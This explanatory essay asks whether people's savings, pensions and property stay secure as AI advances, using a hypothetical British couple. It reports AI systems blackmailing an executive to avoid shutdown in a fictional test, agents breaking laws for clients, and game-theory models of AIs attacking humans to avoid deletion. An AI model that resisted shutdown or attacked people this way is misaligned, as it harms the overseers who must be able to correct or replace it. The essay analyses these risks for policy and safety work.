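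In a 2025 experiment that came closer to real fraud, the researcher Fred Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent scam emails written by AI chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked on a link. After clicking, a victim usually still has to enter a password or send money before losing anything. But an email costs almost nothing to write and send, so a swindler needs very few clicks to make a profit.

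Criminals have also used AI to steal without persuading anyone. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into the systems of at least 17 organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid, with some demands exceeding $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to ask for, but a human chose to commit the crime and would have received the money. It is hard to say how much fraud now involves AI, partly because victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them.

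### Taking for itself

In Project Deal, one employee told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it chose a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf. This was the closest the project came to an AI owning anything, and the agent got the balls without taking anything from anyone.

Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies looks more like the drive for resources that Omohundro predicted. But Fable 5 had been told to make money, and leverage over a competitor was a way to do that, so the plan is weak evidence that it wanted anything for itself. The plan fits Omohundro's argument better, because the argument applies just as well to goals that somebody else has given the agent. Whose goal it was would make little difference to a customer or competitor who lost out.

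In another Anthropic experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did much the same. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and said it knew of no such case in real use. Although this was blackmail rather than theft, it shows that a model could use a person's weakness for its own benefit without being told to.

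AI agents can't legally own anything, so they have had little opportunity or reason to steal for themselves. The lack of known cases of such theft is therefore only weak evidence of how AIs would behave if they could keep what they took.

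## Would governments protect people they no longer depend on?

Ruth and Daniel's garage, fund and pension are secure only as long as the state protects them. Courts have to be willing to act against anyone who takes the garage or the fund, and Parliament could legally halve the pension next year.

A wage limits the damage when the state fails to protect someone's savings. If a swindler had taken Ruth's savings when she was 30 and the police had done nothing, she could have earned the money back. A household that lives on property and a pension can't do that. So as wages fell, people would need the state's protection more, at a time when the state depended less on them.

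### Why states have needed their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have needed people to pay taxes, work and fight. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers built up their states largely to wage war and had to bargain with the subjects whose money and service they needed. A government that depends on its people, like Olson's settled bandit, has selfish reasons to run schools, keep people healthy and protect their property.

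Ruth and her firm together pay roughly £12,000 a year in income tax and national insurance on her salary. If the firm replaces her with the £50-a-month AI service, the government loses that money, because nobody pays payroll tax on the work of AI systems, which, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, are not taxable persons. But the firm would save about £43,000 a year. If it kept all of that as profit, a 25 per cent tax on profits would bring in nearly £11,000.

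The government might therefore lose little revenue at first, although it would have to support Ruth. It would get the money from the firm instead of from her, so it would have more reason to worry about upsetting the firm. If competition then forced the firm to pass its savings on to customers, the revenue from taxing its profits would shrink as well.

Governments have also needed people to carry out their orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign, leak information or work slowly on purpose. AI systems doing the same jobs might never refuse unless someone designed them to.

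Citizens also have the vote, which doesn't depend on their being useful. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because states and companies depend on human labour and thought. Citizens of modern democracies have never lost that implicit control, so it is hard to know how well voting would work without it.

### How the losses could feed one another

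Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any moment when AI seizes power. In the economy, firms replace workers because machines cost less. People then have less to spend, so businesses respond less to what people want and more to what other businesses want.

Firms that run on AI pay a growing share of taxes and can afford the best lobbyists. Officials rely on AI to draft laws and decide cases, until few people could do either without help. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch. Ideas that made people unproductive used to hold back the groups that adopted them. That disadvantage would disappear if the economy no longer needed people to be productive, so the view that humans should stay out of important decisions might spread easily.

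Each loss makes the others more likely. Voters without wages can give less money to campaigns, a government that hears less from them is less likely to tax the machines, and people who get their news from AI may not object. This could happen without any AI plotting it, because each step could make sense to the firm or ministry that takes it. Even a remedy could make things worse. If a government took over the AI firms to share out their profits, it would have an income that did not depend on its citizens' work.

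*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could lose influence in this way while remaining numerous and prosperous. It also argues that handing decisions to AI becomes an existential danger only when people permanently lose the means to change the arrangement. An AI system could decide Daniel's pension claims for years without harming him, as long as he could appeal and Parliament could replace the system.

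Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how people might lose those means. As *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises the argument, institutions delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than people. People's abilities then weaken, which makes it harder for them to resist.

The evidence so far is about individuals and doesn't show whether governments have become less responsive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, found that signs of moderate vulnerability had risen markedly, to about 4 per cent of interactions, by November 2025. Cases where a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief also became more common from June 2025. The second finding comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so a change in who left ratings could explain part of it.

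### The intelligence curse

Some governments already get much of their money without needing their citizens' work. These rentier states live mainly on income from oil or other resources, and they often govern worse and leave more people poor than their wealth would suggest, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future with advanced AI to these states and call the AI version the "intelligence curse".

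Some argue that a ruler whose money comes from natural resources such as oil earns little extra by building schools or keeping the courts fair, and so has less incentive to do either. AI could weaken this incentive further, because it could do the jobs an oil state still needs people for, such as running its wells, army and ministries. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI would keep improving.

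Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI and the firms that use it reached shares like these, Drago and Laine would see that as a sign that the curse had begun.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but overstates it by saying that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. Equatorial Guinea fits the description much better. Like Oman, it had a resource income of slightly above $8,000 per person a year and had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Yet infant deaths there were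 109 per thousand in 2010.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think the difference arose because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to stay in power. This is a problem for the simplest form of the intelligence curse, since a government may look after people it doesn't need if it fears them. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear, and that a ruler who has bought people off can always go back to repressing them.

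Norway did better without any such threat. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, which is true of few countries.

### What oil money does to democracy

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A pooled analysis of 29 of the studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

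In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) reached the opposite conclusion. They followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, to avoid confusing the effects of oil with other differences between nations. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

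In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half their rate after 1980. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in the developing world took control of oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. Consistent with this account, *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* finds that 15 years after a country's oil production peaks, its democracy score is on average about nine percentage points above trend, mainly because of countries that peaked after 1980.

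The evidence on existing democracies is much more mixed. Some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it protects rich democracies and undermines weak ones. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found evidence of a curse when they did not account for whether a country already had institutions that promote democracy.

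Guyana is a recent test. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now supplies over 37 per cent of government revenue. In 2020 someone altered the vote count in the ruling party's favour, and the president took five months to concede. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil was not the cause. Guyana's parties had been fighting over elections along ethnic lines for decades, and the government had begun delaying this one before oil production fully started. However, part of their evidence comes from only 11 interviews, and the effects of oil money may take more than a few years to appear.

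This is fairly good news for Ruth and Daniel, because Britain is much more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea, but people who already live under autocrats have more to fear. Even Norway is a limited guide, though, because it gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have gone on working and paying tax. No democracy has yet been in a position where it needed hardly anyone's work, so we don't know what one would do.

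The history of oil also suggests that it matters whether firms or governments get the income from AI. If governments took most of it, they could share it generously, but they would depend less on their citizens. If firms kept it, governments would depend on the firms. The oil nationalisations of the 1970s offer some comfort because they show that fairly weak states could take control from some of the world's most powerful companies.

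### Losing property without a theft

A government that had stopped caring about people like Ruth and Daniel could take their property by ordinary legal means. AI systems can't vote, but firms run by AI could lobby. Suppose a change in the law moved £10 billion a year from 50 million adults to ten firms. Each adult would lose £200 a year, hardly enough to campaign over, while each firm would gain £1 billion. AI could also help citizens by reading draft laws and writing to their MPs, but the firms would still have far more reason to pay for the best systems and to keep lobbying. If AIs ever got the vote, they could outnumber human voters.

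Land would be an obvious thing to tax. Many economists like land taxes because they don't reduce the supply of land, so Parliament might adopt one for good reasons. Suppose the land under the couple's house is worth £150,000 and the tax is 1 per cent a year. Ruth has lost her job, which leaves them with £16,800 a year. AI firms looking for sites push up land prices by 20 per cent a year, while the couple's income grows by 3 per cent.

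| Years from now | Land tax | Couple's income | Share of income taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,500 | £16,800 | 9 per cent |
| 5 | £3,700 | £19,500 | 19 per cent |
| 10 | £9,300 | £22,600 | 41 per cent |
| 16 | £27,700 | £27,000 | 103 per cent |

After 16 years the tax would exceed their income, without anyone raising the rate or singling out humans. The couple could sell the land for about £2.8 million, but they would then have to find another home in the same market. A government that wanted to protect them could let them defer the tax until they died. Many Native American owners lost their allotted plots over unpaid tax after a similar protection ended.

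Inflation could do similar damage to the pension. If the pension stayed at £1,000 a month while prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would buy about half as much after seven years. Linking it to average prices would only partly protect it. Like Moravec, Kulveit and colleagues warn that land and energy could become too expensive for people. Suppose the average household spends 20 per cent of its money on land and energy, and their prices rise by 20 per cent in a year while all other prices fall by 5 per cent. Average prices don't change, so Daniel's pension doesn't increase. But if he spends half his money on land and energy, including the land and energy used to produce his food, his costs rise by 7.5 per cent.

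A government could also stop enforcing the law without changing it. If it cut the budget for fraud investigations and let the wait for a court hearing grow to ten years, Daniel would keep every right he has now but would probably die before a judge could return his savings.

### The takers might be human

None of these methods requires an AI with goals of its own. The owners of AI companies could lobby for the law that transfers £10 billion, or threaten to move abroad if the government taxed them to support everyone else. Officials who controlled an AI-run police force could ignore the public even if every machine followed the law and its instructions.

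In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who helped to model how fast AI might improve itself, accepts that states may lose their reason to put citizens first. But Davidson doubts that the people who run governments and AI companies would lose power as well, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, despite AI reliably doing what its users want, is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few people, or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what its users want.

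In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks AI might create great abundance and freedom, but also worries that it could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very serious. It would matter little to Ruth and Daniel whether an AI or a small group of people had taken over, unless the people were kinder than the AI.

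### Supporting humans as workers support the old

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who expects capital to earn nearly all income, thinks AIs could have good reasons to keep paying to support humans. He notes that Americans on six-figure salaries give up roughly 20 per cent of their income to support old people. Few of them would voluntarily give that much to a stranger, let alone a retired millionaire, but they pay because the alternatives are breaking the law or leaving a country where they are doing well.

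AIs might make the same calculation. Humans now own the factories, power stations and computers, and an AI that used them under human law would grow faster than one that tried to build its own civilisation in the desert. But Patel admits that workers might well leave if the tax rate were 99 per cent or the law forbade them to work, so he thinks people should not put AIs in that position.

How much tax people could collect from AIs depends on what the AIs could earn outside the system. If an AI firm could make 60 per cent as much outside, it would stay as long as the tax was below 40 per cent. Once AIs had built their own factories, they might make 95 per cent as much outside, and the highest tax they would accept would fall to 5 per cent. But if the economy had grown a hundredfold by then, 5 per cent of it would be more than 12 times as much as 40 per cent of today's economy.

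Daniel's pension is evidence for Patel's view. Daniel has stopped working and will probably never be useful to the Treasury again, but it still pays him every month. Governments have paid pensions to retired people for generations, so they don't support only those who produce something.

But Daniel has advantages that humans might lack among AIs. He votes, and so do millions of other pensioners. Many workers have parents who would need their help if the state stopped paying. As with Hanson's comparison, every worker expects to be old one day, but no AI expects to become human. Workers also think pensioners have earned their pensions by paying in for decades, and AIs might not see payments to humans that way.

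Voting is the advantage people would be most likely to keep. It could protect them better than it now protects pensioners, who are a minority of voters, because humans would make up the whole electorate as long as AIs couldn't vote. But AIs and the firms they ran could pay the tax, leave, or stay and work to change the law, as the rich do now.

Groups that lose their economic importance seldom keep their political power for long, and Britain's aristocracy did not. The monarchy is a more extreme case, since Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name but he has no say in how the government spends it. Humans might likewise end up as the official rulers of a state that AI systems actually run.

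### Would people fight back?

British kings resisted losing their power, however. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule without Parliament. People who saw their influence declining might also resist.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their account, each loss of influence speeds up the next, and they leave out reactions that would slow it. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they think AI will do before it does it, much as customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The result could be mass movements, bans or serious conflict. This makes a slow slide look less likely, but some of the alternatives could also harm people's savings.

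Davidson adds that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it. He expects humans to go on owning capital, and thinks they could easily tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. AI might even strengthen ordinary citizens. Ruth could have a truthful assistant that read every bill, told her which ones threatened her and argued her case. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly predicts that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It suggests that taxes may discourage AIs less than they discourage people, because an AI may have no use for leisure. A government could then raise more revenue from AIs without reducing their output.

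Much of this depends on whom the AI serves. An AI system that faithfully follows the pensions department's instructions may not help Daniel when the department wants to save money. If an AI company provides Ruth's assistant, it may not warn her strongly about a law the company likes. People would need assistants that answered to them and institutions that still had to listen to them.

They would also need to act while they had some leverage. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for passing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to care for citizens. Norway's experience supports acting early, but the country had been a stable democracy for about sixty years when it found oil, and countries that have to adapt to AI are unlikely to have that long.

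## What could make human property more secure?

Lawyers, politicians and AI companies have proposed five main ways for people to use their leverage while they still have it. Some of these conflict, since a country can't both let AIs own property and forbid it. Most also need people to enforce them, which may be difficult if AI systems become stronger than the enforcers.

| Proposal | Threat it mainly answers | Main objection | Status in December 2026 |
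|---|---|---|---|
| Let AIs own property, make contracts and sue | Looting | AIs could come to own most of the economy | Academic proposal |
| Forbid AIs to own property | Displacement of human owners | An AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose | Law in four US states |
| Build AIs that obey the law and are loyal to their clients | Theft, fraud and predation | The law can change, and clients can't check loyalty | Mostly company practice |
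| Spread ownership and tax capital | Displacement | Companies can lobby or move | Bills and company proposals |
| Slow the transition | All three, by gaining time | Rivals may not slow down | Local pauses on data centres |

### Why attack pays under present law

The case for letting AI systems own property starts from the fact that an AI system now belongs to the company that made it. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent. The owner would prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and may legally delete or retrain the old system at any time. An AI that could plan ahead would expect this and have a reason to resist. The police would side with the owner, so the AI would also have a reason to disable people in general.

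*AI Rights for Human Safety* models this as a game between humans and an AI, each of which can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI attacks by permanently ending people's ability to stop it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

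If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So it attacks either way, and humans reason the same way about the AI. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order depends on assumptions, such as that attacking is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

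Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. Promising not to delete it might help a little. In one version of the game, such a promise moves 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys, so the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking. But no such promise would work if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey and keep more than 3,000 to make exploiting it worthwhile, which adds up to more than 4,000. The AI would also doubt a promise that humans could profit by breaking.

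### How small trades change the game

Trade is different because both sides gain. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 from a completed trade and 1 if they don't trade. Without a court, either could cheat and get 5 while the other got nothing, so neither would risk trading. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, cheating gets them only 2, so both keep the bargain.

Humans and an AI couldn't usefully sign a contract not to destroy each other, since no court would be left to hear the case if one of them broke it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designed a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade is worth 3 to each side and leaves both able to trade again, while an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking.

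AIs would need property rights too, because otherwise anyone could take what they earned. They would also need the right to sue people who damaged them. Salib and Goldstein cite Portugal, where the Inquisition focused on rich Jewish merchants and made its victims surrender everything they owned. It kept imprisoning merchants and taking their property even though foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison.

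There is reasonable evidence that trade makes people less violent towards each other. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies were roughly equal in ability, and each side had something to sell.

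The figure of 1,667 trades also does not account for impatience. A footnote in the article suggests that allowing for it would only raise the number of trades needed, but sometimes no number is enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would have to value next year's gains at 80 per cent or more of this year's, and one that traded once a week at 97 per cent or more. Peace therefore depends on trade being frequent, or on each trade being large compared with what an attacker could seize.

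Even then, each side would attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein think a law giving AIs these rights would help by showing them that humans meant to trade.

### If AIs no longer want human labour

AIs could buy people's land and computers only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail after that unless AIs still wanted human work. They think comparative advantage could make AIs want it for a very long time, and give the example of an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. If this AI is short of computer chips, it would rather hire people to look after its servers than use its chips to steer robots. It could pay them in energy or vaccines, which it can spare. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve, because people need energy to live.

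They expect the AI that is short of chips to pay its workers very well. It might for a while, but the wage ceiling that Ruth faced as a cook would also apply, and the AI would have a strong reason to make more chips.

The model also requires that nobody knows which trade will be the last. If both sides knew that AIs would stop needing human work in 2040, each would plan to attack shortly before then and would want to move first.

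Salib and Goldstein propose using the law to keep people useful. An AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. Lawmakers could then forbid AIs from improving themselves without human supervision, buying weapons or political influence, or getting better at the jobs people still do best. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

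A law letting AIs own property could still shrink people's share of the economy, even without any attack. In the game, both sides get 3 from each trade, but a better bargainer usually gets more, as the stronger agents did in Project Deal. If the AI got 4.5 and people got 1.5, people would still do better than the 1 they would get without trade, but their share of all wealth would fall towards 25 per cent. Millidge's reasons for dilution would apply in full once AIs could keep their profits. However, a smaller human share would also make robbing people less tempting, so the law could make people somewhat safer.

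This proposal depends less on human enforcement than one might expect. Small cleaner fish swim into predators' mouths to eat debris from their teeth, and the predators let them leave because they benefit from the cleaning. People could be safe among AIs for the same reason, as long as the AIs wanted what people offered. But if an AI could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and needed nothing from them, rights would not save them from being killed, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

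### Keeping AIs from owning anything

American states have so far moved in the opposite direction by banning legal personhood for AI, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties as people and companies do. Idaho was the first, in 2022. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that Idaho's law also covered animals and the environment, and that AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed another ban in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026).

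Lawmakers have introduced such bills in twelve states. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and that others were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June. Fox News reports that Missouri's bill would expressly bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate roles.

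*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists the sponsors' main motives as religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm, so they don't seem to have had dilution in mind. It also found that many of the bills share almost the same wording and have met virtually no organised opposition. The bans make little difference for now, because AI systems had no rights before them. Their main effect is to stop judges from creating such rights.

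An AI may not need to own property if it can run a company that does. As AI Frontiers points out, the laws already passed don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Missouri's bill would bar AIs from corporate roles, but a human director could still sign whatever an AI recommended.

No American state lets AIs own property, so the bans have not yet faced competition from a state that does. Company law gives some reason to doubt that they would survive it, since a business can register in one state and operate in the others. Most of America's largest companies are registered in Delaware, though few have their headquarters there. Small places would gain most per person from welcoming AI owners. Suppose AIs moved £100 billion to a place that let them own it and paid a tax of 0.1 per cent a year. That would bring in £2,000 per person in a territory of 50,000 people,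 compared with £1.43 in a country of 70 million.

States could refuse to recognise AIs from other countries as property owners, as AI Frontiers suggests they might refuse to recognise marriages between people and AIs. Their own companies would then lose business to rivals in places that did recognise AI ownership. A treaty could prevent this if nearly every country signed it.

While a ban on AI property held, the profits from AI work would go to companies that people owned, which would slow dilution. But the ban would also preserve the conditions that make attack attractive in Salib and Goldstein's game, and an AI without property has no reason to fear a precedent for robbing owners. A ban would probably suffer more than the other proposals if humans could no longer enforce it, because an AI that had outgrown human control could use whatever it wanted without owning it. AI Frontiers favors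 narrower rules, such as keeping AIs out of elections, bank accounts or the stock market, along with small trials of limited legal status.

### AI agents that obey the law

Ruth and Daniel's savings would be safer if the AI systems around them refused to steal even when nobody could catch them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to build agents that obey. These agents would still serve their clients but refuse illegal orders and shortcuts. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its client whenever it expects to get away with it. Several models in the vending-machine tests behaved rather like this.

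O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest in government. Human officials might refuse an illegal order to stop Daniel's pension, but AI henchmen would carry it out. Suing afterwards is often difficult because the law shields governments and their staff from many claims. The article therefore suggests that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in government should first have to show that it follows the law.

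Today's AI models can read statutes themselves, whereas older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. But an agent that knows the law may still break it, and Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether developers can build in obedience that lasts.

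Law-abiding AI would protect people much better from theft than from changes in the law. The officials who broke up Native American land and those who assigned guardians to the Osage were mostly following the law. If Parliament passed a law halving Daniel's pension, a law-abiding AI would pay him half. An AI that refused to violate the constitution would help in some countries, but Britain's Parliament can change almost any law by a simple majority.

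Perfect obedience could be harsh as well. People at the workshop noted that drivers resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they approve of. A human official might give the couple another month to pay their land tax, while an AI might start proceedings the next morning. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about criminal law, constitutional law and the basic rules on causing harm, and don't insist on perfect obedience to every law.

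### AI agents that are loyal to their clients

If the contract allowed it, the company in the first example could charge the couple £400 a month for nothing without breaking the law. A fiduciary duty, like the duty of trustees and lawyers to put their clients' interests before their own, might prevent this. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the AI version of this duty as acting strictly in the user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing.

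Suppose Daniel asks an AI assistant to find the best savings account, and the company behind it has secretly instructed it to favour a partner bank. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that such hidden instructions could breach a duty of loyalty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on the developer, who can breach it even if no one loses money. It argues that even training an assistant to keep people using it may create a conflict of interest, because continued use may not be good for them. The developer would then have to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop acting for the user.

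Workshop participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional tests for imposing fiduciary duties. But the Osage guardians were also supposed to act for their wards, and many robbed them anyway. Daniel would need an independent auditor, possibly another AI, that the first company didn't pay. Even a loyal agent can be outmatched, as the weaker agents in Project Deal were.

For now, AIs' obedience and loyalty depend mostly on their developers. O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, and many governments have endorsed a similar principle for autonomous weapons in a political declaration. The workshop *Proceedings* treat property rights for AIs as a possible alternative if law-following AI isn't ready in time.

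If developers succeeded, these protections would need the least human enforcement, because the AI would restrain itself. But each generation of AI would have to pass the restraint on to the next. If each had a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that the restraint survived would fall to 50 per cent after 69 generations, or about 35 years at two generations a year.

### Public funds and capital taxes

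Honest AI would do little for people who had neither a wage nor property. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would pay some of the gains from AI directly to citizens. The proposal had received more than 400 responses by June. It also includes higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, The Decoder reports, and welfare payments that would start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a starting point.

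Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the major AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). He has introduced a bill for a fund worth $7 trillion, or about $20,000 for each American. The fund would pay each of them roughly $800 a year at a return of 4 per cent, and about $8,000 at 39 per cent, the return that would let Ruth and Daniel live on their present savings. It would therefore replace few people's wages unless returns rose a great deal or the companies grew much larger.

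In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making big AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump also wants the public to get a share of the money from AI, according to Hembree (2026, *Who Gets the AI Money?*). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

Taking half of a company's stock without paying for it is expropriation, even if most voters approve. Sanders would answer that the public is only reclaiming what the companies took from it. But small shareholders would also lose money. If a tenth of the couple's £90,000 fund is in American AI companies, they would lose £4,500, and since they are English, they would get no dividend in return. A government could buy the shares instead, but it would need $7 trillion.

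Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds, such as Norway's oil industry. One difference is that AI companies can move abroad, unlike oilfields. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public fund as insurance against regulation. This is plausible, since a government that owned half of a company would lose money whenever it restrained that company.

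Trammell and Patel's global tax on capital would raise money without the state owning anything. Like a ban on AI ownership, it would have to be global, because capital would otherwise move to places like the territory of 50,000 people. Legislatures would also have to keep the tax in every future budget. A fund has an advantage because it keeps earning dividends without a new vote, but politicians can still reduce what it pays out. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the yearly payment from the state's oil fund roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

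Governments could instead give everyone shares, which would be harder to take back. The history of Native American land suggests that governments shouldn't let people sell these shares, since many Native owners lost plots they were free to sell, while the Osage kept their shared oilfield. The shares could also end at death, because the Osage's inheritable rights to oil income, called headrights, gave heirs a reason to murder their relatives.

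A public fund or a tax moves wealth between people without changing humans' total share, so it doesn't make looting by AIs harder or less profitable. It would protect people mainly by giving more voters an income to defend. If humans could no longer enforce their claims, a share in a public fund would be worth no more than any other share.

### Slowing the transition

These measures all take time to pass, and people would have more time if AI advanced more slowly. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a week of human work to a year in about 20 months. At half that speed, it would take about 41 months. The extra 20 months would help, but it isn't much time, since four states needed four years to pass short bills that hardly anyone opposed.

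A slower transition would also help workers directly. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep growing if automation is gradual enough.

Calls for delay now come from both American parties, though mostly because of local opposition to data centres. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, notes that Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, have both called for a halt to new ones. Byrne compares the mood to that of London's millers, whom many people suspected of burning down the city's first steam-powered mill. Steam power spread anyway, and a halt in Texas may likewise just move construction elsewhere. A country that slowed down alone could face more capable AIs owned by others.

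Extra time helps people only if they use it, as many Native American owners found when the protection of their plots ended. A slowdown must also be enforced, but mostly at the beginning, while people still can. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could visit them. Once AI systems could build and defend their own data centres, nobody could slow them down.

It would be safer for a government to limit chips than power stations, because an AI that is short of chips has a reason to hire people, while one that is short of energy has a reason to let them starve.
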